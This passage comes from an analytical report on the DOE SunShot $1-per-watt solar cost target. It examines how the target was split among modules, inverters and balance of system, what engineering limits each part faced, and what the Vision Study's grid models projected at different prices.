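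Inverters raise the same issue. The staff suggested building a small inverter into each module to reduce electrical work on site, which they thought could account for as much as 78% of installation hours at a large plant. That might raise the cost of power electronics but cut BOS costs by more. The staff saw the danger and wrote that the project's success depended on each program understanding the challenges in the other areas, but three separate price targets give people little reason to accept a higher cost in one part to save more in another.

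### Two other ways to divide the dollar

DOE could have split the dollar by engineering potential, setting the largest cuts for the parts with the most room to improve. The white paper partly does this in its passage on BOS, where the staff estimated that installation labor would have to fall to about 5 cents and mounting and racking hardware to about 20 cents. Those are cuts of 87% for labor and 20% for racks from the figures in the detailed list for 2010. The staff were thinking of machines that could install panels the way a combine harvests a field, which would eliminate most of the labor but not the supports.

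These estimates conflict with the proportional split elsewhere in the paper. That split allows 17 cents for racks, wiring and all other hardware together, but the estimate for racks alone is 20 cents. It also allows 19 cents for labor and overhead, which is generous if labor costs only 5 cents.

Lushetsky also used unequal cuts to divide the 50 cents for everything except the module: 66% for inverters and maintenance, 50% for wiring and installation, and 33% for racks and other components. These cuts come on top of the savings from raising module efficiency to 25%, which would shrink the racks but not the inverter. The total cut in rack costs would therefore be well above 33%, perhaps around 60%, so the total cuts would be less unequal than the three percentages listed.

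Engineering potential makes much less difference to the division between the module and everything else. DOE staff thought that the two leading types of module would have trouble getting below about 73 cents per watt (silicon) and 63 cents (cadmium telluride). The Rocky Mountain Institute (RMI), an energy research organization, held a design workshop on the other costs in June 2010. RMI (2010) concluded that near-term improvements could bring these costs, including the inverter, down to between 60 and 90 cents per watt for large systems. Even the lowest of these module and non-module figures add up to $1.23. Reducing both by the same percentage to reach a dollar leaves between 41 and 55 cents for the module, a range that comfortably includes DOE's 50 cents.

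Another option is for DOE to spend each additional research dollar on the part whose cost it expects that dollar to reduce most, until the predicted total reaches $1/W. Each part's predicted cost at that point would become its target. This would reach the goal for the least money, but it requires an estimate of how each part's cost responds to research spending.

The survey by McVeigh and colleagues is the closest DOE had to such an estimate. The experts forecast costs for 2020 with no DOE research funding for PV, with the planned $140 million a year, and with twice that. In their forecasts, the first $140 million lowered the median price of a large plant by about 68 cents per watt. About half of the reduction came from the module, 4% from the inverter and the rest from other costs. The second $140 million lowered the price by another 25 cents, 69% of it from the module.

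For a rough comparison, the next table divides the $1.20 that had to be cut from the 2016 forecast in the same proportions as each of these two reductions.

| Rule | Module | Power electronics | BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published targets | 50 cents | 10 cents | 40 cents |
| Proportional to the 2016 forecast | 48 cents | 8 cents | 44 cents |
| Engineering limits, scaled to a dollar | 41–55 cents | 45–59 cents, including BOS | – |
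| Cheapest next reduction, based on the first $140 million | 44 cents | 13 cents | 43 cents |
| Cheapest next reduction, based on the second $140 million | 22 cents | 3 cents | 75 cents |

The last row isn't a realistic target, since 22 cents for a whole module is less than the staff allowed for its materials alone. It extends a pattern seen over a 25-cent reduction to a reduction nearly five times as large. The survey is also weak evidence for this purpose. Only five experts gave estimates for large plants, and McVeigh and colleagues didn't trust the inverter results because so few people had provided them. The experts judged DOE's PV budget as a whole, so their answers partly reflect where DOE was already spending its money. They noted, for instance, that the department was doing little research on making inverters last longer.

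Still, DOE staff would have struggled to use this rule in 2010 because, as the two bottom rows show, the module's target varies by a factor of two depending on which part of the survey it comes from. The proportional split needed only one forecast, and the result hardly depended on which forecast the staff chose. It was weaker at the lower level, where the paper's engineering estimates implied very different cuts for labor and racks. DOE didn't apply one percentage to everything later, either. In its chart of home systems, the cuts range from about 59% for BOS hardware to 76% for soft costs.

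### A draft for discussion

The staff wrote the white paper as a starting point for the workshop, so it would be unfair to judge the split as a finished plan. The paper's main table is titled a "potential" cost breakdown. Lushetsky's slides open with a disclaimer that consists only of the old joke that it is tough to make predictions, especially about the future.

For that purpose, a proportional split has advantages. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and it doesn't favor one group of researchers over another. It also gives specialists something definite to object to. An inverter engineer who thinks 10 cents is impossible, or too easy, can propose a different number. If enough people do this, the split improves, so it matters little that the first version was crude.

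The defense works only if the numbers remain open to revision, and some of the white paper's wording was already firm, such as its statement that the cost of power electronics "must be cut". By April 2011, eight months after the workshop, DOE was soliciting research proposals for SunShot. The trade report *SunShot program earmarks $170M for PV projects* (2011) lists the same 50, 40 and 10 cents as the levels to which costs must fall for the initiative to succeed.

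## What each component would have had to achieve

DOE staff divided the 2016 forecast by 2.2 to get three target prices, then used engineering estimates to check whether anyone could build the parts that cheaply. Many of these estimates came from NREL's bottom-up cost models, which add up the cost of every material, process step and hour of labor.

### The limits of the leading modules

The simplest way to forecast module prices was to extend the historical trend. Since 1976, prices had fallen by about 20% each time cumulative world production doubled, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's Vision Study. Lushetsky's forecast that silicon modules would reach 50 cents per watt in 2030 apparently came from extending trends of this kind, as did a forecast of 2021 for cadmium telluride modules.

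Lushetsky warned, however, that the trend might not continue. NREL modeled the cost of a module with all the improvements that engineers already knew how to attempt. A silicon wafer in 2010 was about 180 microns thick, and sawing it wasted another 140 microns of silicon as dust. NREL assumed that manufacturers would eventually make 80-micron wafers without sawing, which would cut silicon use per wafer by three quarters. It also assumed copper contacts instead of silver ones, and cells that converted 24% of sunlight into electricity, not far below silicon's theoretical limit of 29%. Even with these improvements, U.S. Department of Energy staff put the price of a silicon module at about 73 cents per watt. They thought the cost of ordinary materials such as glass would then limit further reductions.

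The estimate for cadmium telluride was 63 cents per watt. It was based on a goal announced in June 2009 by First Solar, the leading manufacturer, to cut its manufacturing cost to 52 cents per watt, which would allow a selling price of 63 cents. To get there, First Solar had to raise module efficiency by 32%, to about 14%, and cut manufacturing cost per square meter by 26%. DOE staff called these assumptions optimistic because efficiency had been stuck near 11%.

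The staff may have been too pessimistic. Those two improvements together reduce the cost per watt by 44%, so First Solar must have started from about 93 cents. Lushetsky's slides give its cost as 76 cents in the second quarter of 2010, so it had already made about 40% of the reduction in roughly a year. The 63 cents was also one company's goal for the next few years, which is a weak basis for a lower limit.

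The next table shows how efficient each module would have had to be to sell for 50 cents per watt if its price per square meter stayed the same.

| Module | Price per watt | Efficiency | Price per square meter | Efficiency needed for 50 cents/W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon, 2010 | $1.70 | 14.4% | $245 | 49% |
| Silicon, best case | $0.73 | 21.5% | $157 | 31% |
| Cadmium telluride, 2010 | $0.98 | 10.8% | $106 | 21% |
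| Cadmium telluride, best case | $0.63 | 14.4% | $91 | 18% |

Even in the best case, silicon would have needed an efficiency above its theoretical limit. It could reach 50 cents only if materials, manufacturing or profit margins also became cheaper than the models assumed. Cadmium telluride would have needed 18%, slightly more than the 17% that laboratory devices had achieved. (Whether prices stopped at these levels is a matter for a later section.)

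### What DOE thought a 50-cent module would need

DOE staff nevertheless required modules to be more than 25% efficient. By the arithmetic above, an 18% module could have met the 50-cent target, but installers would have had to mount and wire a much larger area of modules for the same power. The staff thought balance-of-system (BOS) costs couldn't fall meaningfully without more efficient modules, so they seem to have set the 25% requirement at least partly to reduce those costs.

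The white paper focuses mainly on thin films, which manufacturers deposit in layers a few microns thick, because they had the widest gap between factory and laboratory efficiency. Modules made from copper, indium, gallium and selenium were 10% to 11% efficient in production, while laboratory cells exceeded 20%. Since indium and gallium are scarce, the white paper also suggests a related material that uses zinc and tin instead. It is less positive about organic solar cells, which still needed breakthroughs in both efficiency and lifetime.

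By 2012 DOE was less definite, and the Vision Study says only that efficiencies above 25% "may be required". Efficiencies that high proved unnecessary. Smart Cities Dive reported in 2017 that large plants with fixed mounts cost $1.03/W on average, mostly because module prices had fallen sharply. Even now, NLR's *Utility-Scale PV*, part of the laboratory's cost database, assumes an efficiency of 24% for 2030 in its conservative scenario.

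The staff also wanted modules to last at least 30 years. A longer life doesn't change the installed price, but it gives the buyer more years of electricity. At 7% interest, a plant that lasts 30 years has to earn about 8.1 cents a year for each dollar spent, compared with 9.4 cents for one that lasts 20 years. Ignoring maintenance, the 20-year plant would have to cost about 85 cents per watt to match a 30-year plant at a dollar per watt.

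Factories had to become cheaper too. The staff set a limit of 70 cents per watt of yearly output, which they considered about half the cost of the best thin-film factories of the time. Silicon factories cost even more, at three to four times the white paper's earlier limit of 63 cents, or roughly $1.90 to $2.50. But DOE's documents are inconsistent about how far factories were from this goal. The Vision Study puts new factories at $1 to $2 per watt, while its discussion of manufacturing capacity cites First Solar's annual report for 2009 for a cost as low as 64 cents. If that figure covers the same expenses, First Solar had met the 70-cent limit before the workshop.

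The white paper predicted that a 50-cent module would "almost certainly" not use traditional thick glass or much purified silicon. Lushetsky estimated that the glass, the plastic sealant and the backing sheet cost about $18 per square meter, a quarter of the $68 allowed for all materials. Frames and other structural parts could take up another quarter. Glass is also heavy, and the staff put the cost of shipping modules at 8 to 10 cents per watt. They hoped that manufacturers would instead print or deposit cells on long rolls of metal or plastic.

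These figures are a good reason to look for a substitute, but they don't justify "almost certainly". At 25% efficiency, $18 per square meter is about 7 cents per watt, which leaves 16 of the 23 cents for everything else. Glass is also very good at keeping out moisture for 30 years, and a flexible module needs another way to do that.

### Power electronics

The 10-cent inverter target was less ambitious than the 50-cent module target. The engineering firm Munro & Associates found that inverters for consumer products cost only 1 to 5 cents per watt, according to *Achieving Low-Cost Solar PV* (Bony, Doig and colleagues, 2010), the full account of the Rocky Mountain Institute's June 2010 workshop. Solar inverters have to last longer and do more for the grid, so they will probably always be more expensive. But forecasters already predicted that their cost would fall from about 25 cents per watt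 to between 10 and 15.

Lifetime was the harder problem. To meet the white paper's goal, inverters would have to last 30 years, two to three times as long as those of 2010. If an inverter and each replacement cost 10 cents per watt, then at 7% interest one replacement after 15 years is equivalent to paying another 3.6 cents at the start, and replacements after 10 and 20 years are equivalent to another 7.7 cents. An inverter with a short life could therefore meet the 10-cent target but cost the owner nearly 18 cents, plus the labor of replacing it.

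DOE staff blamed much of the short life on electrolytic capacitors, components that store charge and smooth the flow of power. They listed failure rates of 0.2% per 1,000 hours for electrolytic capacitors and 0.025% for ceramic ones. At those rates, an inverter with ten capacitors that runs 4,000 hours a year has about a 55% chance of at least one capacitor failing within ten years if they are electrolytic, and about 10% if they are ceramic. Designers used electrolytic capacitors because they store more energy in a given space, so replacing them meant inventing circuits that needed less storage.

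Another approach was to shrink the inverter. A megawatt-scale unit weighed over 10,000 pounds, much of it in a transformer built for the grid's 60 cycles per second. A transformer can be much smaller if the current inside the inverter alternates faster, but ordinary silicon switches couldn't combine high speed with high voltage. The staff expected that silicon carbide switches could handle 13,000 volts and switch up to 50,000 times a second. With suitable magnetic materials, the transformer's core could then shrink from 8,000 pounds to less than 100.

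The staff's other idea was to put a small inverter in every module, which would save electrical work and limit the effect of a shaded or faulty module on its neighbors. But the electronics would have to survive about 100°C on the back of the module, and a 20-megawatt plant with 250-watt modules would need 80,000 inverters. If 1% failed each year, 800 would need replacing annually. Bony and colleagues found that this prospect worried owners and financiers, and that the small inverters then on sale cost more than central ones.

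DOE later relaxed the lifetime requirement. The Vision Study assumes that inverters for large plants last 15 years in 2010 and 20 years in the SunShot scenario, with one replacement at 10 cents per watt. The white paper's efficiency requirement of more than 95% was already easy to meet, since the staff estimated existing inverters' losses at about 4%.

### The balance of system

Hiring less specialized workers would have been the cheapest way to cut labor costs, but DOE staff estimated that using general or roofing contractors would save at most 19%. They allowed 5 cents per watt for labor, or $1 million for their 20-megawatt benchmark plant. At the electrician's rate quoted in the white paper, that pays for about 13,700 hours of work, enough to employ 13 people for six months instead of 100.

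The staff therefore proposed automating the work. Machines already existed that drove posts into the ground, and the staff wanted one that also attached the racks, mounted the modules and connected the wiring. Their model was the combine harvester, which could process 200 acres a day, more than the area of the whole benchmark plant. They also suggested unrolling flexible modules across a field, the way farmers cover strawberry beds with plastic, and building solar cells into roofing so that roofers would do most of the installation as part of their usual work.

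None of these proposals included a cost estimate, and it isn't clear how the staff arrived at 5 cents for labor and 20 cents for racks. The Rocky Mountain Institute's workshop provides a better check because its participants worked from actual designs. More than 50 experts met in San Jose for three days to look for savings the industry could achieve within five years using ordinary rigid modules. They aimed for 50 cents per watt for everything except the module, which matches DOE's combined targets for BOS and power electronics.

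They missed the target, but their 60 to 90 cents was far below the roughly $1.60 of the best existing ground-mounted plants. *Achieving Low-Cost Solar PV* (Bony and Newman, 2010), a set of slides on the workshop, breaks down the savings for one ground-mounted design. Structural costs fell by 56%, electrical costs by 66%, and the cost of business processes, such as permitting and finding customers, by 44%.

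Much of the structural saving depended on reducing wind loads. Engineers at the workshop estimated that racks and foundations would cost up to 75% less if there were no wind, and that fences, gaps between panels and staggered rows could reduce the wind's force by 30% to 35%. But under the American standard for structural loads, written with buildings in mind, designers often couldn't count the shelter of a fence in their calculations. The standard would have to change before most developers could build the cheaper rack.

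The workshop participants estimated much smaller savings in installation time than DOE did. They thought crews could install a 10-megawatt plant in 5.5 weeks instead of nine, mainly by assembling panels into larger units on site and lifting them into place by crane. They estimated a larger reduction for business processes, with a one-megawatt project taking three months from start to finish instead of 24. They also wanted developers to abandon fewer projects halfway, because the successful projects have to pay for the failed ones. Some participants put the failure rate at 90% for certain types of project.

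Bony and colleagues concluded that cutting non-module costs to 50 cents a watt or less would require new approaches, such as solar cells built into buildings. This broadly supports DOE's view of how difficult the task was. The industry could see how to cut these costs by half or a little more, but not by the two thirds that a one-dollar plant required.

### How module efficiency affected the other costs

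Many of a plant's costs depend mostly on the area of its modules, so these costs fall per watt as the modules become more efficient. The next table shows the effect for a one-megawatt plant at the two efficiencies Lushetsky compared, 14.4% (a typical silicon module in 2010) and 25%. The two costs are invented: $50 per square meter for racks and the labor of mounting them, and 20 cents per watt for the inverter.

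| | 14.4% efficiency | 25% efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Power per square meter | 144 watts | 250 watts |
| Module area needed | 6,944 m² | 4,000 m² |
| Racks and mounting | 34.7 cents/W | 20.0 cents/W |
| Inverter | 20.0 cents/W | 20.0 cents/W |
| Total | 54.7 cents/W | 40.0 cents/W |

The racks and mounting become 42% cheaper per watt without being improved. The inverter's cost per watt stays the same because its size depends on the plant's power, so the total falls by only 27%.

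Lushetsky made the same comparison with DOE's estimates and found that efficiency alone was not enough. The non-module costs in the slides appear to add up to $1.42/W with 14.4%-efficient modules and $1.13/W with 25%-efficient modules, against a goal of $0.50/W. These totals include maintenance, so they are higher than the installed costs alone. A 74% increase in efficiency thus reduced non-module costs by only about 20%.

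If each total consists of a fixed cost per watt and a cost that falls as area shrinks, the fixed part is about 74 cents. Even a module of unlimited efficiency would therefore have left the rest of the plant well above 50 cents per watt, so DOE needed cheaper inverters, wiring and installation methods no matter how much modules improved.

Redesigning the plant and improving the modules would have worked much better together. The Rocky Mountain Institute's ground-mounted design cost 68 cents per watt without the module, including about 31 cents for the structure. If that design assumed modules with an efficiency of around 14.4% and all its structural costs were proportional to area, switching to 25% efficient modules would have saved another 13 cents, reducing the total to 55 cents.

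A separate module price target could also mislead, because a module's value depended on its efficiency. By Lushetsky's totals, a 25% efficient module was worth 29 cents more per watt than a 14.4% efficient one, so a plant using 25% modules at 75 cents per watt would have cost slightly less per watt than one using 14.4% modules at 50 cents.

The institute's 68 cents subtracts a 20-cent saving inside the module, where better electronics would make some wiring and protective components unnecessary. Without that saving, the design cost 88 cents. Adding the 68 cents to the price of a module that already included the saving would have counted it twice.

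The choice of module also determined which racks were possible. Bony and colleagues recommended making racks lighter by using the stiffness of glass modules for part of the support, while DOE staff wanted to get rid of the glass. Both ideas could save money, but a plant couldn't fully use both, so BOS researchers couldn't tell which rack to design without knowing which kind of module would be used.

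Later experience confirmed the link between efficiency and other costs. NLR's *Documenting a Decade of Cost Declines for PV Systems* cites high-efficiency modules as an example of progress in one area lowering costs in others, since installers need fewer of them.

### The barrier table

Near the end of the white paper, DOE staff listed the technical problems that stood between eight kinds of module and the target. They borrowed the format from the semiconductor industry, whose research consortium, Sematech, had drawn up detailed roadmaps of what the next generation of chips would require. The staff grouped the problems under three requirements: 25% efficiency, a price of $125 per square meter (50 cents per watt at that efficiency) and 30 years of reliable operation. These are some of the entries, in simpler language:

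| Module type | Barrier to 25% efficiency | Barrier to $125 per square meter | Barrier to 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monocrystalline silicon | Electric charge lost at the cell's surfaces | Amount of silicon used; price of glass | Loss of output after exposure to light |
| Cadmium telluride | Electric charge lost at defects in the material | Slow, costly deposition of the thin film | Moisture and oxygen leaking through flexible covers |
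| Organic | Poor absorption of red light | Producing pure ingredients at industrial scale | Lasting more than five years |

The staff sorted problems into four categories, from best to worst, by the state of their solutions. In the first, manufacturers already had a solution and were optimizing it. In the second, a solution was known and factories could adopt it. The third covered problems with only an interim solution, and the fourth was labeled "Manufacturable solutions are NOT known".

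The word "manufacturable" matters because factories often can't reproduce laboratory results. Researchers had already made cells over 20% efficient from copper, indium, gallium and selenium, but a manufacturer needs to produce the same quality over square meters of material, quickly and with little waste.

A problem in the last category might still be solved. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) marks such problems in red, and most of its red areas lay within five years of its publication. Chipmakers were used to planning around inventions that did not yet exist, and they had 30 years of steady progress from making the same kind of component smaller. DOE staff, by contrast, were comparing eight technologies, several of which might never work commercially.

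DOE's version had no dates, so a reader couldn't tell which problems researchers had to solve first to meet the 2017 deadline. It also covered only modules. For the other half of the dollar-per-watt target, the staff listed a few desirable features, such as systems that snap together and don't need specialized labor to install. They didn't classify the obstacles to a 30-year inverter or an automated installation machine by whether anyone knew how to overcome them.

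The three columns also depended on each other. A 20%-efficient module would have to sell for $100 per square meter, not $125, to meet the same 50-cent-per-watt target, so a manufacturer that fell short on efficiency would have to meet a lower cost limit.

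## What the SunShot Vision Study added to the targets

The U.S. Department of Energy's SunShot Vision Study kept the one-dollar-per-watt target without recalculating it, extended the component targets to rooftop systems, and estimated how much solar the country would build at the target prices and at several higher ones. Those estimates are the best evidence from the period on whether a 75% cut was a sensible target.

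### Component targets for rooftops

For large plants, the U.S. Department of Energy kept the white paper's split. It added one for each rooftop market.

| | Large plants | Commercial roofs | Homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module | 50 cents | 52 cents | 54 cents |
| Power electronics | 10 cents | 11 cents | 12 cents |
| BOS | 40 cents | 62 cents | 84 cents |
| Total | $1.00/W | $1.25/W | $1.50/W |

BOS accounts for 44 cents of the 50-cent-per-watt difference between a home system and a large plant. A typical home system was only 3 to 5 kilowatts, so the installer had to spread the cost of finding a customer, getting a permit and sending a crew over very few watts. The modules also passed through several distributors, and each added a markup.

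Rooftop systems could cost more because they compete with retail electricity. The study's models put the average retail price at 10.1 cents per kWh in 2010, about 77% above Lushetsky's wholesale average. But rooftop panels also produce less, with an average capacity factor of about 15% in the models compared with 23% for large plants. Together, these figures mean that a watt on a roof earns only about 15% more per year than a watt in a large plant. (Homeowners usually pay more than the average retail price, so their advantage is somewhat larger.)

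Each commercial figure in the table is exactly halfway between the other two, so that column probably came from averaging them. The rooftop targets cut the price of every component by a similar proportion, 70% to 74% from the study's rounded 2010 prices, while the cuts for large plants range from 50–67% for power electronics to 80% for BOS. The U.S. Department of Energy later divided the 84 cents for home BOS into 19 cents for hardware and 65 cents for soft costs.

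### The three models

Most of the study's results come from the Regional Energy Deployment System (ReEDS), an NREL model that calculates the cheapest way to supply the country's electricity. As the U.S. Department of Energy explains in an appendix, ReEDS divides the contiguous United States into 134 areas and the year into 17 blocks of time, such as winter nights and summer afternoons. The inputs include the price of each kind of power plant, fuel prices, local sunshine and wind, and forecast demand. For every second year up to 2050, ReEDS calculates which plants and power lines to add and how much to run each plant. In simplified form, it minimizes this sum over all technologies, areas and time blocks:

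**total cost = new capacity × fixed cost + generation × (fuel + variable maintenance) + new transmission × its cost**

The solution must satisfy many constraints. Generation plus imports must cover demand in every area and time block, and each area needs enough dependable capacity to exceed its peak demand by 13% to 17%. A gas plant's full capacity counts toward this requirement, but PV counts only for the part of its capacity that the grid can rely on when it is needed. That part is large when demand peaks on summer afternoons. As the country adds PV, the hours when the grid still needs other plants move into the evening, and the dependable share of PV capacity can fall close to zero.

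Homeowners don't buy solar panels to minimize the cost of the national grid, so NREL simulated rooftops separately with its Solar Deployment System (SolarDS) and fed the results into ReEDS. SolarDS uses local sunshine, electricity rates, loan terms and taxes to calculate how long a system takes to pay for itself. For a business, this payback time is the number of years in which money would double at the system's rate of return, so a 10% return corresponds to about 7.3 years. Curves based on surveys and expert estimates then give the largest share of customers who would ever buy at that payback time. Adoption approaches this ceiling along an S-shaped curve:

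**share of ceiling reached = (1 − e^(−(p + q)T)) ÷ (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p + q)T))**

Here *T* is the number of years PV has been on the market, *p* reflects how readily people buy on their own initiative, and *q* reflects how readily they copy others. NREL varied *p* and *q* so that shorter payback times lead to faster adoption. Finally, SolarDS applies the result to a database of buildings, leaving out shaded and unsuitable roofs.

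The SunShot Vision Study checked the 2050 system from ReEDS by simulating it in GridView, a commercial program from the engineering company ABB that electric utilities use to schedule their power plants hour by hour. The simulated plants met demand in every hour of the year. About 5% of the wind and solar electricity was wasted, more than half of it between April and June, when solar output is high and demand is low.

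The check was limited to 2050 and assumed that a single operator, or perfectly functioning markets, could coordinate every plant in the country. The analysts also had to add transmission equal to 12% of the 2010 capacity between areas, compared with 11% in the scenario with little solar. None of the three models covered the local distribution networks that rooftop systems connect to.

### What the models predicted at a dollar per watt

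The U.S. Department of Energy compared two main scenarios. The price of large PV plants falls to $1.00/W by 2020 in the SunShot scenario and to $2.51/W in the reference scenario. The SunShot scenario also includes cheap concentrating solar power (CSP), which uses mirrors and has its own price target. The table gives capacity in gigawatts (GW), or thousands of megawatts.

| | Reference, 2030 | SunShot, 2030 | Reference, 2050 | SunShot, 2050 |
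|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV capacity | 34 GW | 302 GW | 94 GW | 632 GW |
| CSP capacity | 2 GW | 28 GW | 3 GW | 83 GW |
| Solar share of electricity demand | 1% | 14% | 3% | 27% |
| Average retail price of electricity | 12.0 cents/kWh | 11.4 cents/kWh | 13.9 cents/kWh | 13.0 cents/kWh |

In the SunShot scenario, solar supplies 14% of electricity demand in 2030, with 11% from PV and 3% from CSP. Before 2030, solar mostly replaces electricity from natural gas. Afterwards it mostly replaces coal, and by 2050 the power sector's carbon dioxide emissions are 28% lower than in the reference scenario.

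The study also gives the present value of the electricity system's total cost through 2050, which is about $3.31 trillion in the reference scenario and $3.15 trillion in the SunShot scenario, a saving of nearly $160 billion. Ten years of funding at the $425 million that Chu requested for 2012 would have cost $4.25 billion, so SunShot would have been worthwhile even if it had caused only 3% of that saving.

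The U.S. Department of Energy used a preliminary run of ReEDS and SolarDS for the white paper's projection of 389 GW of PV in 2030, with 232 GW in large plants and 157 GW in distributed systems. The Vision Study projected 302 GW, which is 22% lower, with about the same percentage drop in both categories. Higher rooftop prices and competition from cheap CSP probably explain some of the difference. Total solar generation hardly changed, at 654 billion kWh from PV alone in the white paper and 642 billion kWh from PV and CSP together in the study. Solar's share in 2030 is 14% in both documents.

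### The forecast without a breakthrough

The $2.51/W in the reference scenario came from the engineering firm Black & Veatch. The SunShot Vision Study also contains a much lower forecast of what large plants would cost in 2020 without SunShot. Before the initiative began, NREL had worked with companies to model steady improvements in silicon and cadmium telluride modules. The U.S. Department of Energy compared the results with the targets.

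| Price in 2020 | Reference scenario | Steady improvement | SunShot target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large plants | $2.51/W | $1.70–1.90/W | $1.00/W |
| Commercial roofs | $3.36/W | $2.00/W | $1.25/W |
| Homes | $3.78/W | $2.30/W | $1.50/W |

NREL's assumptions were fairly optimistic. It assumed that silicon modules would sell for about $1.01/W and be 21.5% efficient, that inverters would cost up to 66% less, and that installation materials and labor would cost up to 50% less. It also assumed that competition would reduce rooftop installers' overhead and profit to the level of ordinary electrical contractors.

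DOE's analysts concluded that steady improvement wouldn't be enough to meet the targets and that new technology would probably be needed. NREL's forecast also supports DOE's decision to set targets for the other parts of the system. If modules cost $1.01 per watt and a large plant costs $1.70 to $1.90 per watt, everything else accounts for 69 to 89 cents. Even with modules at 50 cents, the plant would still have cost $1.19 to $1.39 per watt.

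### What smaller price cuts would have achieved

In another appendix, the SunShot Vision Study reports model results for price cuts of only 50% and 62.5%. The study applied these percentages to both large PV plants and rooftop systems, and made comparable cuts for CSP.

| Price of large PV plants in 2020 | Cut from 2010 | All solar, 2030 | All solar, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.51/W (reference) | 37% | 40 GW | 100 GW |
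| $2.00/W | 50% | 130 GW | 200 GW |
| $1.50/W | 62.5% | 270 GW | 470 GW |
| $1.00/W (SunShot) | 75% | 330 GW | 715 GW |

Capacity grows fastest as the price falls from $2.00 to $1.50 per watt. This is the threshold that the analysts placed somewhere below $2/W. The growth is probably so fast partly because ReEDS minimizes cost. Where gas power is slightly cheaper than solar, the model adds almost no large solar plants, and once solar becomes slightly cheaper, it adds a lot of them. Real utilities have different contracts, sites and opinions about the future, so the real increase would probably have been more gradual.

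These runs are strong evidence against stopping at a 50% cut, but they make a weaker case for going from 62.5% to 75%. By 2030, the 62.5% cut produces more than four fifths of the capacity in the SunShot scenario, and cutting another 50 cents per watt adds only 60 GW.

That 60 GW is probably too low because the analysts limited how fast the market could grow. Yearly installations could at most double every two years and could not exceed 15 GW. The limits were meant to prevent a boom followed by a collapse, and they held back large PV plants before 2030. They made little difference by 2050. In that year, the last 50-cent reduction adds 245 GW, almost as much as the 270 GW from the previous one.

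The table supports a target well below $2.00, as did the break-even prices of $0.79 to $1.47 calculated earlier, but even its 2050 figures don't show that $1.00 was the best target. To show that, DOE would have had to compare the value of each further price cut with the cost of achieving it, and the table gives only the amount of solar the country would build. The analysts also didn't include a price below $1.00, so the table can't show whether a 75% cut was too modest.

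The table also shows that the gain from meeting the SunShot targets depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with the reference scenario, meeting them adds 290 GW of solar by 2030. But NREL expected $1.70 to $1.90 per watt from steady improvement alone, which lies between the two middle rows. Linear interpolation between those rows gives roughly 160 to 210 GW without SunShot, so meeting the targets adds only 120 to 170 GW, about half as much. The $160 billion saving would presumably shrink too.

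### How much depends on the assumptions

The two main scenarios differ in maintenance cost as well as installed price. In 2020, maintaining a large PV plant costs $46 per kilowatt a year in the reference scenario and $7 in the SunShot scenario. The costs already differ in 2010, at $51 and $20. At the white paper's charge rate of about 8.6%, an extra $39 per kilowatt a year is equivalent to adding 45 cents per watt to the price of the plant. The runs with smaller price cuts kept SunShot's other assumptions, so some of the increase from 40 to 130 GW apparently comes from cheaper maintenance.

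The *SunShot Vision Study* also held solar prices constant after 2020 in the SunShot scenario but let them keep falling in the reference scenario. Solar prices had been falling since the 1970s and were unlikely to stay flat for thirty years, so the 2050 results are conservative in this respect. A later NREL study, *SunShot 2030 for Photovoltaics (PV)* (2017), considered even cheaper PV and projected that solar could supply 41% to 64% of electricity in 2050 if storage also became much cheaper.

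Black & Veatch supplied the costs of the competing technologies as well, in a report not yet published when the Vision Study came out. The white paper had taken its figures from an unnamed engineering consultancy, quite possibly the same one, and the U.S. Department of Energy had called them "placeholders" that it had not reviewed. The Vision Study assumes that solar becomes 75% cheaper, but that the cost of building coal, gas and nuclear plants and onshore wind farms is the same in 2050 as in 2010.

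Cheaper competing energy sources only slightly reduced the amount of solar power projected for 2050. When the U.S. Department of Energy assumed better and cheaper wind power, along with improvements in other renewables, wind capacity in 2050 rose by 164% and solar capacity fell by 8%. Cutting the price of natural gas by $1.50 to $2.00 per million BTU lowered solar's share in 2050 from 26.9% to 25.5%. Most of the additional gas power replaced coal.

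The SunShot Vision Study added six percentage points to the return that investors would require from a new coal plant, to reflect the risk of future climate policy. This raised the capital cost of a new coal plant in the model by about 41%. The premium works somewhat like a carbon tax, which the study does not include, and it helps solar most after 2030, when solar mainly replaces new coal plants.

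The analysts also applied the fixed-mount target of $1.00/W to plants whose panels track the sun. If tracking raises yearly output by a fifth, a fixed plant would have to cost about 83 cents per watt to produce electricity as cheaply as a tracking plant at $1.00/W. A price of $1.20/W for tracking plants would have been closer to the target. By interpolation between the bottom two rows of the table above, that price would have reduced solar capacity in 2050 by at most 100 GW, or about 14%.

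Two other details of the model partly offset each other. ReEDS adds 12 cents per watt to the cost of large plants for connecting to the grid, which the one-dollar target doesn't include. It also assumes that all of these plants have the output of the best solar site in their area.

In a follow-up to the study, *Sensitivity of Utility-Scale Solar Deployment Projections in the SunShot Vision Study*, Eurek, Denholm and colleagues (2013) varied eight assumptions across 45 runs. The installed price of solar was the most important influence, but electricity demand also had a large effect. If demand stayed flat instead of growing by 1% a year, large PV and CSP plants reached only 90 to 236 GW in 2050, even with the SunShot targets met, compared with 475 GW in the original scenario. Under the least favorable combination of assumptions, projected large-scale solar capacity at SunShot prices was lower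 than under the original assumptions at twice those prices.

NREL's companion paper, *Sensitivity of Rooftop PV Projections in the SunShot Vision Study* (2013), found that projected demand for rooftop systems in the SolarDS model depended heavily on assumptions other than price, especially customers' financing terms.

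## How the component targets were matched to funding programs

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) had to pay companies, universities and laboratories for work that might lower each component's price, because it didn't make or install solar panels itself. DOE's undated slides, *Revitalizing American Competitiveness in Solar Technologies*, connect the component targets to this spending in a chart titled "SunShot Funding Philosophy." The chart starts with a 2010 price of $5.71/W for a home system and goes down in five steps to the SunShot target of $1.50/W. Under each step, DOE listed the programs it expected to produce the saving.

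The slides probably date from 2012, because they describe plans for a prize that DOE launched that September. Ramesh mentioned "our waterfall chart" to pv magazine in October 2011, so an earlier version probably existed by then.

DOE had also organized its staff around the parts of a solar plant, following the three-way split of the dollar. According to the slides, one group handled modules and solar thermal technology, another power electronics and grid integration, and a third BOS. By 2014 there were five teams, one solely for soft costs, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Tackling Challenges in Solar* (2014), a catalog of SunShot-funded projects.

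### The steps from $5.71 to $1.50

| Step | Price before | Price after | Cut | Share of the total cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power electronics | $0.42/W | $0.12/W | $0.30/W | 7% |
| BOS hardware | $0.46/W | $0.19/W | $0.27/W | 6% |
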